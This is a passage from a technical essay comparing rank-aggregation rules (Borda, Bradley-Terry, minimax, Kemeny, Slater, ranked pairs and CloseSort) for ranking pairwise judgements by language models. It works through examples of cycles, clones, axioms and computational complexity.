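| Property | Copeland | Borda and Bradley-Terry | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Yes | Yes | No |
| Condorcet consistency | Yes | No | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of clones | No | No | No |
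| Local independence | No | No | No |
| Reinforcement | No | Yes | No |

Borda's rule and Bradley-Terry can rank a Condorcet winner second because they use only each option's total number of wins. In the four-option example, if four of A's wins over C are transferred to C, four of C's wins over D to D, and four of D's wins over A to A, each of these options gains four wins and loses four, so both rules still return BADC. But A now beats C by 3, and A and C each beat D by 1. This removes the cycles, and the majorities give the ranking ABCD. Both rules put A second, although it beats every other option, and put D above C. Transfers around a cycle also don't change least-squares scores, which underlie the Hodge decomposition of margins into a ranking part and a cyclic part.

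Copeland's rule returns ABCD on the altered data because A, B, C and D have 3, 2, 1 and 0 pairwise wins. Minimax puts A first but still ranks D above C. Minimax is mainly a rule for choosing a winner, and its order below first place can be uninformative. If every voter ranks the options ABC, then B and C each lose unanimously to A, so minimax ties them even though every voter prefers B to C.

Clones can change which option comes first under any of these rules. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A comes first. Now add C, which all five voters rank just below B. Three ballots are now ABC and two are BCA. Under Borda's rule, A beats both rivals by 1 and scores 2, while B loses to A by 1 but beats C by 5, so it scores 4 and takes first place. Bradley-Terry also puts B first.

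Under Copeland's rule, listing D twice in the four-option example would put B ahead of A, because B beats D and A does not. Under minimax, clones can put an option first even though it loses to every other option. Suppose 27 voters rank A, B and C next to each other, nine each in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and 14 of them rank D below all three while 13 rank it above. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 9 votes, and all three beat D by 1. D comes first because its worst defeat is the smallest.

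Random error gives clones another advantage. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that a company can gain from entering the same model twice in a Bradley-Terry ranking, even when voters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Each copy gets its own sample of votes, and the company benefits from whichever copy is luckier. In simulations based on the public Arena rankings, some models rose seven or more places after their makers added one copy. An experimenter who lists one outcome in two wordings and reports the higher position could similarly overstate its rank.

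As a remedy, Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models in advance. No model may then score higher than any model its company ranked above it. A company with two copies of a model has to guess which will do better, so the second copy brings almost no advantage.

Borda fails local independence because removing C, the last option in its ranking BADC, changes the order of the others. The Borda scores become 7 − 3 = 4 for D, 3 − 1 = 2 for B and 1 − 7 = −6 for A, so D rises from third place to first and A falls from second to last. The original order of A, B and D depended on their results against C.

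### The case for scores

Scores are easy to compute and to check. For Copeland's rule, Borda's rule and minimax, one pass through the table of margins is enough, and anyone can see which results produced an option's score. An option's Borda scores from separate batches of answers also sum to its score for the combined batch, which is why Borda's rule satisfies reinforcement.

Bradley-Terry can also rank options when many pairs have never been compared. A list of 100 outcomes has 4,950 pairs, and the model can estimate strengths from a fraction of them, as long as a chain of wins leads from every option to every other. This makes it practical for long lists, such as the outcomes in studies of language models' values.

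Fitted strengths also come with error estimates. Chiang and colleagues compute these both by refitting the model to resampled data and with the sandwich estimator, a formula that remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. In the four-option example, which has 126 answers, the difference between two log strengths has a standard error of about 0.31. B leads A by 0.05 and last-place C by 0.34, so the answers barely separate first place from last.

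The same answers are much better evidence that the model does not fit. The fitted strengths give D a 51 per cent chance of beating C, but D won only 6 of 21 comparisons, or 29 per cent. They give A a 56 per cent chance of beating D, but A won only 33 per cent. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, a chi-squared test would show a mismatch this large across the six pairs less than 1 per cent of the time. An experimenter who published only the ranking would leave out the cycle, which is the clearest pattern in the data.

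Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, give a theoretical argument for counting wins. They make no assumption about the choice probabilities, which may contain cycles. They seek to recover the order of the options by *τ*, the probability of beating an option drawn at random from the list. Each of the *n* options faces every other in *r* trials, and each trial takes place with probability *p*. If neighbouring options in the true order differ in *τ* by at least 8√(log *n* / (*npr*)), sorting by the number of comparisons won recovers the whole order with probability at least 1 − 1/*n*¹³. They also show that no method can reliably identify the top options when the gaps are much smaller than this, so the threshold can be improved only in its constant. *Achievability and Impossibility of Exact Pairwise Ranking* (2021) later did so.

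Shah and Wainwright call their method Copeland counting, but it counts comparisons won rather than opponents beaten. The two counts are the same with one comparison per pair, but with 21 per pair their method is Borda's rule. Their theorem shows that counting finds the order of average win rates about as efficiently as any method could, but not that this order is right when preferences are cyclic. Finding the order of average win rates is the same as finding the right order only if the options have an underlying order in which a higher option does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. No such order exists in the four-option example, where A does better than D against C but D beats A.

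In simulations with 500 options, counting recovered the top quarter in every trial that met the theorem's conditions, including some where one option created cycles. Spectral MLE, an algorithm designed for Bradley-Terry data, often failed when the data did not follow that model. A full maximum-likelihood fit would have returned the same order as counting, because every pair had the same number of comparisons.

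Even an efficient method may need many answers. If the true probabilities in the four-option example equal the observed shares, putting B ahead of A by two standard errors would take more than 3,000 answers per pair. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, analyses how errors accumulate as the list grows. If a language model compares each pair of texts once in each order and errs with probability *ε* each time, the best of *N* texts gets a perfect score with probability (1 − *ε*)^(2(*N* − 1)). At an error rate of 10 per cent, this probability is 43 per cent for five texts and 2 per cent for twenty. Li concludes that such rankings scale poorly, although a text can lose a comparison or two and still come first.

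The choice of rule hardly matters on some data. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) applied 72 ranking methods to 20 language models that had each answered the questions from four mathematics competitions 80 times. Depending on the competition, between 19 and 34 methods gave exactly the same order as average accuracy, and most of the others came close. But the paper's pairwise counts could not produce cycles. A model wins a comparison when it answers a question correctly and its rival does not, so its margin is the difference between their numbers of correct answers. Preferences have no such common measure, and the rules disagree in the four-option example.

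## Kemeny's and Slater's rules: the ranking that contradicts the data least

In the four-option example, Borda's rule, minimax and Bradley-Terry return BADC, which contradicts three majorities, although ABCD contradicts only one. Kemeny's and Slater's rules avoid such results by searching all possible rankings for the one that contradicts the data least. They measure contradiction differently. For a ranking R:

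Kemeny cost(R) = sum of *m*(Y, X) over all pairs where R puts X above Y but Y beats X

Slater cost(R) = number of such pairs

Slater's rule is a version of Kemeny's rule that ignores the margins of the pairwise majorities, as Lampis (2021) notes in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*.

John Kemeny proposed his rule in 1959 for ranked ballots. It defines the distance between two rankings as the number of pairs they order differently, and picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, explains why this is the same as minimizing the total margin of the contradicted majorities. Any ranking disagrees with at least the smaller side of every pairwise vote, and contradicting a majority adds its margin to the total disagreement. In the four-option example, the smaller sides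 add up to 45 of the 126 answers, so ABCD disagrees with 45 + 7 = 52 answers and BADC with 45 + 17 = 62.

### Removing arrows until no cycle remains

The pairwise results can be drawn as arrows, each running from the winner of a pair to the loser. A ranking contradicts the arrows that point upwards in it, and removing those arrows leaves no cycle. Conversely, if removing some set of arrows leaves no cycle, at least one ranking agrees with all the arrows that remain. Finding the best ranking therefore means finding the set of arrows with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every cycle, which computer scientists call a minimum feedback arc set. Slater's rule gives every arrow a weight of one, and Kemeny's weights each arrow by its margin.

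In the four-option example, every ranking must contradict at least one majority in the cycle A > C > D > A, whose margins are 11, 9 and 7. Every ranking therefore contradicts margins totaling at least 7, the quantity Kemeny's rule minimizes, and at least one majority, the count Slater's rule minimizes. D's win over A is part of all three cycles in the example, so removing that win leaves no cycles, and both rules return ABCD. The table compares this ranking with some others.

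| Ranking | Majorities contradicted | Kemeny cost | Slater cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | D over A | 7 | 1 |
| BACD | D over A, A over B | 8 | 2 |
| BDAC | C over D, A over B | 10 | 2 |
| DABC | C over D, B over D | 12 | 2 |
| BADC | C over D, D over A, A over B | 17 | 3 |

A beat B by 11 answers to 10, so if one of those 11 had gone the other way, both rules would have put B first. Kemeny's rule would have returned BACD, and Slater's a three-way tie between BACD, BCDA and BDAC.

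The two rules disagree when one large majority conflicts with several small ones. If D had beaten A by 13 instead of 7, Slater's rule would still return ABCD, but Kemeny's would return BDAC, because the majorities BDAC contradicts, C over D and A over B, have margins that total only 10.

### The most likely true order

The reasoning behind the crime-policy example gives Kemeny's rule a statistical justification for any number of options. Suppose again that there is a true order and that each answer independently agrees with it with the same probability *p*, above one half. If R is the true order and *s*(R) of the *N* answers agree with it, the probability of the observed answers is

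*p*^*s*(R) × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *s*(R)) = (1 − *p*)^*N* × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*s*(R)

Only *s*(R) depends on the ranking. Since *p* / (1 − *p*) is greater than 1, the most likely ranking is Kemeny's, the one that agrees with the most answers. An experimenter can find it without knowing *p*.

When three options form a cycle, Kemeny's rule breaks it at the smallest margin, as Condorcet recommended. According to Young, Condorcet became confused when he tried to extend the method to four or more options. Young gave a correct general solution two centuries later in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988).

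The most likely ranking need not be very likely. In the four-option example, suppose all 24 rankings are equally likely beforehand and each answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. ABCD then has a 38 per cent chance of being the true order, and BACD has a 26 per cent chance.

The most likely ranking also need not start with the option most likely to be best. At an accuracy of 55 per cent, ABCD is still the most likely order, but B has a 39 per cent chance of being best and A has a 36 per cent chance, because B comes first in several other fairly likely rankings, such as BACD and BDAC. Young notes that Borda's rule, which puts B first here, sometimes gives the better estimate of the single best option.

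The assumption of independent answers is more realistic for a language model that answers each question in a fresh conversation than for a person filling in a ranked ballot. The assumption of equal accuracy is harder to defend, because options of similar quality should be harder to tell apart. The data also count against it. If ABCD is the true ranking, D's 14 to 7 win over A must be due to errors. The accuracy that best fits ABCD is 74/126, or 59 per cent, and at that accuracy a given pair would go the wrong way by 14 to 7 or more less than 2 per cent of the time.

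Kemeny's rule also makes sense when there is no true order to find. If ballots express conflicting values, the ranking with the smallest total distance to them is a kind of median. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) proposes a mean instead, which minimises the sum of the squared distances. Young prefers the median because extreme ballots have less influence on it. In his example, 21 of 41 voters submit the ballot ABC, five BCA, four CAB and eleven CBA. The median is ABC, the majority's ranking, but the mean is BAC. The squared rule also needs complete ballots, so an experimenter who has only separate pairwise answers cannot use it.

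### From margins to log-odds

*Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* allows accuracy to differ between voters. The most likely order still minimises the total weight of the votes it contradicts, but each vote now has weight log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is that voter's accuracy. Young calculates that a voter who is right 90 per cent of the time should count about 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60 per cent of the time. An experimenter who pools answers from several language models could weight them this way if their accuracy were known.

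The probabilities can also differ between pairs. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, start from *p*(X, Y), the probability that X belongs above Y, and score a ranking by multiplying these probabilities over all its pairs. Their derivation uses the log-odds

*W*(X, Y) = log(*p*(X, Y) / *p*(Y, X))

Placing X above Y instead of below it multiplies the score by *p*(X, Y) / *p*(Y, X), which adds the log-odds *W*(X, Y) to the score's logarithm. The highest-scoring ranking is therefore Kemeny's ranking with log-odds in place of margins.

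In practice, the vote shares are used to estimate the probabilities. In the four-option example, the log-odds are 1.16 for A over C, 0.92 for C over D, 0.69 for D over A, 0.49 for B over C, 0.29 for B over D and 0.10 for A over B. The best ranking is still ABCD. A unanimous pair would have infinite log-odds, so Liu and colleagues add half a vote to each side. A 21-to-0 result then counts 3.4 times as much as A against C, compared with 1.9 times if the weights are margins.

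The choice between margins and log-odds matters most when some pairs have more answers than others. Suppose the experimenter asks about D and A 42 times, and D wins 28 to 14, the same share as before. The margin doubles to 14, so Kemeny's rule now returns BDAC. The log-odds do not change, so the ranking based on them is still ABCD. Margins are appropriate if each answer is new evidence about a true order. If the answers are samples of a language model's own tendencies, extra samples measure a tendency more precisely but don't make it stronger, so log-odds are the better choice.

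### What singles out Kemeny's rule

Young and Levenglick (1977) proved in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* that, among rules that return one or more rankings, only Kemeny's satisfies neutrality and two other conditions.

- Reinforcement, extended to cover ties: if two groups of voters have any optimal rankings in common, those are exactly the optimal rankings for the combined group.
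- The Condorcet condition: if X beats Y, no optimal ranking places Y directly above X. If they tie and are neighbours in an optimal ranking, exchanging them gives another optimal ranking.

Kemeny's rule meets the Condorcet condition because swapping two adjacent candidates leaves the order of every other pair unchanged. If Y is ranked directly above X but X beats Y, swapping them reduces the ranking's total disagreement with the voters by X's margin, so the original ranking was not optimal. By the same argument, a Condorcet winner always comes first. The rule satisfies reinforcement because the disagreement for two groups combined is the sum of the disagreement in each. A ranking that minimizes disagreement in both groups therefore also minimizes the total, and any ranking that does not minimize it in both has a higher total.

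Borda's rule violates the Condorcet condition in the four-option example by putting D directly above C. Slater's rule satisfies both the Condorcet condition and neutrality, so by the theorem it fails reinforcement.

A rule that only names winners cannot satisfy both reinforcement and Condorcet's principle, which elects every unbeaten option. Young and Levenglick prove this with a construction that also works for the 27 voters behind the four-option example. Suppose a rule elects A alone from their ballots. D beats A by 7, so add 34 voters with the ballot ADBC and 27 with DABC. Among the added voters, A beats every other option, so the rule elects A alone, and reinforcement then requires A alone to win the combined vote. But there A and D tie and both beat B and C, so Condorcet's principle requires both to win. The same construction works for any other winner, because every option loses to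 some other.

Kemeny's rule avoids this conflict because reinforcement for rankings applies only when the groups share an entire ranking. Two batches of a language model's answers could produce different Kemeny rankings that both start with A, and the Kemeny ranking of the combined data could still start with another option.

Young also characterises Kemeny's rule as the only one that treats all voters equally, treats all options equally, and satisfies Pareto, reinforcement and local independence. It satisfies local independence because any order of neighbouring options that fit the votes better would also improve the whole ranking. In the four-option example, removing D leaves the ranking ABC, and removing A leaves BCD. Adding options that end up at the bottom therefore cannot change the order of those above them.

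### Duplicates and tied rankings

Both rules fail independence of clones, because listing an option twice doubles the penalty for contradicting its results. Suppose the experimenter in the four-option example lists A in two wordings with identical margins against the others. Ranking both copies above D now contradicts two of D's wins by 7, for a total of 14. Contradicting C's win over D and B's losses to both copies gives a smaller total, 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. Kemeny's ranking therefore becomes B, D, the two copies of A, then C, so duplicating A has moved it out of first place. Slater's rule returns a tie between two rankings, one of which starts with D, and with three copies of A it puts D first outright.

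Several rankings can also tie for contradicting the data least. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021), in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, give an example with the three ballots ABCD, CADB and BCDA. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 1, and D loses to all three. Breaking the cycle at any point contradicts one majority of 1, so the optimal rankings are ABCD, BCAD and CABD, which all put D last but differ on who comes first.

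Ties are more common under Slater's rule because it ignores margins. For options A, C and D from the four-option example, Kemeny's rule returns only ACD, while Slater's also returns CDA and DAC. Software that prints a single optimal ranking can hide such ties, so an experimenter should check whether other rankings are also optimal.

### The cost of finding the best ranking

Checking every ranking is practical only for short lists. Ten options have 3.6 million rankings, and 18 have about 6.4 quadrillion. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that Kemeny's problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm that always solved it in polynomial time would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Slater's problem is NP-hard too, even when no pair is tied.

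The problem is hard even with three voters. With two it is easy, since each ballot is an optimal ranking. Researchers had already proved hardness for every even number of voters from four and every odd number from seven, which left three and five. Peters settled both with a proof for three voters, a case that had been open for 25 years. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the key construction in about four hours, starting from a proof for five voters that it had also found. Peters then simplified the argument with the help of language models, which also formalised it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

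The proof translates another hard problem, MAX CUT, into an election. MAX CUT is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between them. Each point becomes six large groups of candidates, ranked in one of two orders depending on the point's side. Each link adds two more candidates, which add less contradiction with the data if the link's endpoints are on different sides. A fast method for finding the ranking that contradicts the data least would therefore also find the best division.

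Even checking whether a proposed ranking is optimal is hard. Anyone can disprove optimality by presenting a ranking that contradicts the data less, but there seems to be no comparably short proof that a ranking is optimal. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that this checking problem is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem whose "no" answers have short proofs.

Deciding whether a given option comes first in some optimal ranking is harder still, under standard assumptions. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* credits Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel with proving that this problem is complete for the class Θ₂ᵖ under Kemeny's rule. Lampis proved the same for Slater's rule, even with seven voters. Problems in this class can be solved in polynomial time with a small number of calls to a solver for NP problems. Here, each call can check whether some ranking's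 total disagreement with the data is at most a given number, which halves the range of possible values for the minimum. Once the minimum is known, one more call checks whether a ranking that achieves it puts the option first.

These results concern the worst case, and many real lists are manageable. If the options fall into groups where every member of a higher group beats every member of a lower one, no cycle crosses between groups, so each group can be ranked separately. The difficulty then depends on the size of the largest group rather than the length of the whole list. Short lists are also easy to rank. For example, *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Kemeny's rule to combine rankings of six language models.

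Dynamic programming guarantees an optimal ranking by solving the problem for small sets of options first. Let *f*(S) be the lowest Kemeny cost of ranking the set S. Some option X comes last in the best ranking of S, so

*f*(S) = the smallest value, over all X in S, of *f*(S without X) + the sum of X's winning margins over the rest of S

For A, C and D, the total is 7 with D last, 9 with C last and 11 with A last, so *f* is 7, the smallest of these. The method evaluates 2^*n* sets instead of *n*! rankings. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it took 0.44 seconds for 18 options. Its running time grows in proportion to *n* × 2^*n*, so 30 options would take about 50 minutes and 40 would take nearly seven weeks, though memory may run out sooner.

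Integer programming has no such fixed limit, although its running time depends on the data. Young gives a formulation with a variable *x*(X, Y) that equals 1 if X ranks above Y and 0 otherwise. The solver maximises the sum of *w*(X, Y) *x*(X, Y) under two sets of constraints:

*x*(X, Y) + *x*(Y, X) = 1

*x*(X, Y) + *x*(Y, Z) + *x*(Z, X) ≤ 2

The second line forbids cycles of three options. This also rules out longer cycles, because when every pair has a winner, any cycle implies one of length three. Ranking 100 options requires 4,950 pairwise decisions and 323,400 constraints on triples. Solvers can start with a few of these constraints and add others only when a solution violates them.

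Approximation algorithms can handle longer lists, but they don't guarantee an optimal ranking. One picks an option at random, puts the options that beat it above it and the rest below, and repeats this within each part. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* also mentions a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which can bring a ranking's total disagreement with the data within any chosen percentage of the minimum, but takes longer as that percentage shrinks. Coming close to the minimum doesn't guarantee a ranking similar to the optimal one. In the four-option example, BACD's total disagreement is only 14 per cent higher than ABCD's, but it has a different option in first place.

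Kemeny's and Slater's rules also belong to Aazami and Bray's family of orderings. Ranked pairs, at the other end of that family, requires no such search.

### Solving a special case by sorting

Liu and colleagues found a class of data with cycles for which the exact problem is easy. Their algorithm, CloseSort, applies when the table of log-odds has rank two. This means that each option X can be represented by an arrow in the plane with coordinates (*x*(X), *y*(X)), such that for every pair

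*W*(X, Y) = *x*(X) *y*(Y) − *y*(X) *x*(Y)

This expression is the determinant of the two arrows, and its absolute value is the area of the parallelogram they span. It is positive, and X beats Y, if the shorter turn from X's arrow to Y's is anticlockwise. Three arrows spread around a circle can therefore form a cycle. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every arrow has the same height, so only one coordinate varies and no cycle is possible.

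Any table for three options has rank at most two, so A, C and D from the four-option example can illustrate the method. The arrows in the table reproduce their log-odds of 1.16, 0.92 and 0.69. CloseSort adds a closing arrow equal to minus the sum of the others, so all the arrows laid end to end return to their starting point.

| Arrow | Coordinates | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0° |
| C | (0, 1.16) | 90° |
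| D | (−0.79, −0.69) | 221° |
| Closing arrow | (−0.21, −0.47) | 246° |

The algorithm sorts the arrows anticlockwise by direction and returns the options in that order, starting just after the closing arrow. Here it returns ACD, which reverses the weakest preference in the cycle, D over A.

The arrows, laid end to end in the order of a ranking and followed by the closing arrow, form a polygon. Twice its signed area, with clockwise loops counted as negative, equals the sum of the log-odds *W*(X, Y) over all pairs with X above Y. The closing arrow doesn't affect this sum, because its determinants with the other arrows cancel. The best ranking is therefore the one whose polygon has the largest signed area. If two neighbouring arrows turn clockwise, exchanging them increases this area. Sorting all the arrows by angle gives a convex polygon with the largest possible area. Once the arrows are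 known, sorting takes time proportional to *n* log *n*. For 18 options it took 52 microseconds, about 8,400 times faster than dynamic programming.

The polygon also shows how secure the result is. Let *δ* be the smallest determinant of any two neighbouring arrows in the sorted circle, including the closing arrow. If *δ* is positive, the best ranking is exactly e^*δ* times as likely as the runner-up. In the three-option example, *δ* is 0.22, the determinant of D and the closing arrow, so ACD is 1.25 times as likely as the runner-up, DAC.

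Real tables seldom have exactly rank two, so Liu and colleagues split the table into its closest rank-two approximation and a remainder. They prove that the approximation's best ranking is also the best for the full table if the sum of the remainder's absolute values over all pairs is less than *δ*. Any higher threshold would fail for some remainder. Even if the sum exceeds *δ*, it limits how far the ranking's log-likelihood can fall below the maximum for the full table.

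This test can fail to confirm a correct ranking. For all four options in the example, the rank-two approximation accounts for 96 per cent of the sum of squared log-odds, and CloseSort correctly returns ABCD. But the remainder totals 0.70 and *δ* is 0.29, so the test does not confirm this ranking. In the paper's experiments, random remainders of up to four times *δ* never changed the best ranking, while remainders chosen to target the weakest point changed it as soon as they exceeded *δ*.

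Earlier algorithms for rank-two data used only the winner of each pairwise comparison, so they solved Slater's problem. In random rank-two tables, Slater's ranking did not maximise the likelihood in 15 per cent of cases with four options and 64 per cent of cases with 32.

The approximation can also filter out noise. Liu and colleagues simulated 5,120 sets of 14 options whose true log-odds had rank two, and sampled answers for every pair. CloseSort's ranking fitted the true probabilities better than the exact optimum for the raw data did in 69 per cent of cases with four answers per pair, and in 86 per cent with 64. These simulations favour CloseSort because the true log-odds had the form it assumes, but CloseSort also came closer to the optimum than Borda's rule did on cyclic judgements by real language models.

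CloseSort needs a value for every pair, since the polygon's area includes all of them. If some pairs have no answers, an experimenter can fit the arrows to the observed pairs and use them to predict the rest. The resulting ranking is the best one for the fitted model, and it can depend on predicted values for pairs that nobody compared.

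## Ranked pairs: accepting the strongest comparisons first

Kemeny's rule compares whole rankings, which can take a very long time on long lists. Ranked pairs considers one pairwise result at a time, starting with the largest margin, and never reverses a decision. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) introduced the rule with a story about a school election. When Tideman was 12, he ran for class treasurer against Michelle and nominated her best friend, Charlotte, to split her vote. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. He later looked for a voting rule under which this tactic would not work.

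### The procedure

1. Sort the pairwise results by margin, with the largest first.
2. Go down the list and accept each result, unless it would close a cycle with results already accepted. Refuse it in that case.
3. At the end, place X above Y if a chain of accepted results leads from X to Y.

In the four-option example, the rule refuses only one result.

| Result | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
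| A over C | 11 | Accept |
| C over D | 9 | Accept |
| D over A | 7 | Refuse, because A beats C and C beats D |
| B over C | 5 | Accept |
| B over D | 3 | Accept |
| A over B | 1 | Accept |

The ranking is ABCD, as under Kemeny's and Slater's rules. Before the last step, BACD was still possible, so A ranks first only because it beat B by 11 votes to 10.

The procedure always produces a complete, transitive ranking if every pair has a nonzero margin and no two margins are equal. Suppose option X beat option Y. If the procedure accepted this result, X ranks above Y. If it refused the result, a chain of accepted results already led from Y to X, so Y ranks above X. Every pair therefore has an order. No pair can have both orders, because a chain from X to Y and another from Y to X would form a cycle. The order is transitive because a chain from X to Y followed by a chain from Y to Z leads from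 X to Z.

Each option in the ranking beats the one directly below it. If Y had beaten X, the option directly above it, the rule could have rejected that win only because a chain of accepted wins already led from X to Y through other options. Those options would then rank between X and Y, so X would not be directly above Y. A Condorcet winner always ranks first because it never loses, so none of its wins can be part of a cycle.

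The procedure is fast. 100 options produce 4,950 pairwise results, and before accepting each one, a computer must check whether a chain of accepted results already puts the two options in the opposite order. This takes fewer than 25 million steps in total.

Ranked pairs uses the margins only to sort the results. Margins, vote shares and log-odds all give the same order when every pair has the same number of answers, so the choice between them doesn't affect the ranking. The choice can matter when some pairs have more answers than others. With twice as many answers about D and A in the same proportions, ranked pairs returns BDAC if it sorts by margin and ABCD if it sorts by vote share. Kemeny's rule returns the same two rankings, BDAC with margins and ABCD with log-odds.

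### A reply to every overruled majority

Any ranking of cyclic data overrules at least one majority. Zavist and Tideman (1989) show in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule* that if ranked pairs puts X above Y although Y beat X, a chain of pairwise wins leads down the ranking from X to Y, each by a margin at least as large as Y's win over X. In the four-option example, D beat A by 7, but the ranking puts A above D because A beat C by 11 and C beat D by 9. The majority that preferred D to A may object, but keeping D above A would mean overruling at least one of these two larger majorities.

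The chain exists because the rule rejects a result only when already accepted results lead from its loser to its winner. The rule processed those results earlier, so their margins are at least as large.

Zavist and Tideman call a ranking with this property a stack, and prove that the stacks are exactly the rankings that ranked pairs can return. If the margins are all different, there is only one stack. To see why, suppose that R is a stack. While all accepted results agree with R, another that agrees with R cannot close a cycle, so the rule accepts it. If a result disagrees with R, the chain from its loser to its winner has larger margins, so the rule has already accepted that chain and rejects the result. The procedure therefore ends with R.

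Borda's ranking of the same data, BADC, is not a stack. It ranks D above C, although C beats D by 9 and every chain from D to C starts with D's win over A by 7.

A computer can check whether a ranking is a stack by looking for one chain per pair, which Brill and Fischer point out in *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method* takes only polynomial time. An experimenter can therefore publish a ranked pairs result in a form that others can easily verify. Checking that a ranking is optimal under Kemeny's rule, by contrast, is coNP-complete.

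### Clones and removed options

Clones have equal margins against every other option, so any chain that passes through one clone has an equally strong counterpart through another. Adding a clone therefore doesn't make the rule reject a result between other options that it would otherwise accept. Tideman proved that ranked pairs is independent of clones when no pair is tied and the only equal margins are those that clones create.

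If the four-option example lists A twice in different wordings, Kemeny's rule moves both copies below B and D, but ranked pairs keeps both ahead of B, C and D. Ranked pairs rejects D's win over each copy because it contradicts a chain of already accepted wins leading from that copy through C to D. The number of copies makes no difference, because the rule never adds up the margins of the wins it rejects.

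Ranked pairs also avoids minimax's clone problem. In the earlier example with 27 voters, minimax elects D although D loses to all three clones. Ranked pairs first breaks the cycle among the clones, then accepts all three wins over D and puts D last. Tideman considered such cases so unlikely that most electorates might reasonably prefer minimax for its simplicity. Simplicity matters less to an experimenter with a computer who wants a full ranking.

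Ranked pairs satisfies local independence because it overrules a pairwise result only when a chain of accepted wins contradicts it. That chain always leads down the ranking, so it uses only options ranked between the two in question. Removing the first or last option therefore leaves every chain between the remaining options intact, though removing an option from the middle can break one. Without C in the four-option example, no chain overrules D's win over A, and the ranking becomes BDA, as it does under Kemeny's rule.

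Tideman proved that ranked pairs is monotonic for first place, meaning that if X comes first and a voter moves X up, X still comes first. The guarantee doesn't extend to lower places. With six options, extra votes for X against a single rival can move X from second place to third, because weakening the rival's win over X can make the rule accept a pairwise result it had previously rejected.

### Where ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule disagree

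A second example, again with 21 answers per pair, separates the two rules.

| Result | Votes | Margin | Decision under ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y over Q | 18 to 3 | 15 | Accept |
| Y over P | 17 to 4 | 13 | Accept |
| X over Y | 16 to 5 | 11 | Accept |
| Q over X | 15 to 6 | 9 | Refuse, because X beats Y and Y beats Q |
| P over X | 14 to 7 | 7 | Refuse, because X beats Y and Y beats P |
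| P over Q | 11 to 10 | 1 | Accept |

Ranked pairs returns XYPQ, which contradicts two pairwise wins with margins of 9 and 7, a total of 16. Kemeny's rule returns YPQX, which contradicts only X's win over Y, by a margin of 11. The two rankings differ only in the position of X, which is first under ranked pairs and last under Kemeny's rule.

YPQX is not a stack because X beats Y by 11 and no chain from Y to X is strong enough to match that margin. The strongest chain goes through Q, and its weaker result has a margin of only 9.

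Aazami and Bray place Slater's rule, Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs in one family, which they call p-orderings. For a positive number *p*, the *p*-ordering is the ranking R with the smallest value of

cost(R) = sum of *m*(Y, X)^*p* over all pairs where R puts X above Y but Y beats X

Raising *p* increases the penalty for overruling a large margin relative to the penalty for overruling a small one. In the second example, only two rankings can have the lowest penalty.

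| *p* | Cost of XYPQ | Cost of YPQX | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (Slater) | about 2 | about 1 | YPQX |
| 1 (Kemeny) | 9 + 7 = 16 | 11 | YPQX |
| 2 | 81 + 49 = 130 | 121 | YPQX |
| 3 | 729 + 343 = 1,072 | 1,331 | XYPQ |

As *p* approaches 0, every overruled result counts as about 1 regardless of its margin, which gives Slater's rule. The best ranking changes when *p* is about 2.24, where 9^*p* + 7^*p* equals 11^*p*.

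Aazami and Bray prove that when all margins are different and nonzero, every sufficiently large *p* gives the ranked pairs order. For such *p*, the *p*th power of each margin exceeds the sum of the *p*th powers of all smaller margins. The ranking with the lowest total penalty must therefore agree with the comparison that has the largest margin, then with the next largest if possible, and so on, even if this means contradicting many comparisons with smaller margins. Ranked pairs accepts or rejects comparisons in the same order and by the same rule.

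How large *p* must be depends on the data. In the four-option example, every *p* gives ABCD, because every ranking overrules at least one margin of 7 or more, and ABCD overrules only the margin of 7.

Aazami and Bray prove that the penalty for overruling a result must be a constant times a power of its margin if it meets a few simple conditions. The penalty must depend only on the size of the margin, change continuously with it, and never fall as it grows. Multiplying all the margins by the same number must also multiply all the penalties by a common factor, so that copying every ballot ten times leaves the ranking unchanged. Choosing a rule from this family means deciding how much more a large majority should count than a small one.

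### Should one strong comparison outweigh two weaker ones?

The case for ranked pairs is strongest when some options are near-copies. P and Q have similar margins in the second example, losing to Y by 13 and 15 and beating X by 7 and 9. If they are two wordings of the same outcome, their wins over X are largely one finding counted twice. Kemeny's rule puts Y first when the list contains both wordings, but it puts X first if the experimenter removes either one, returning XYP without Q and XYQ without P.

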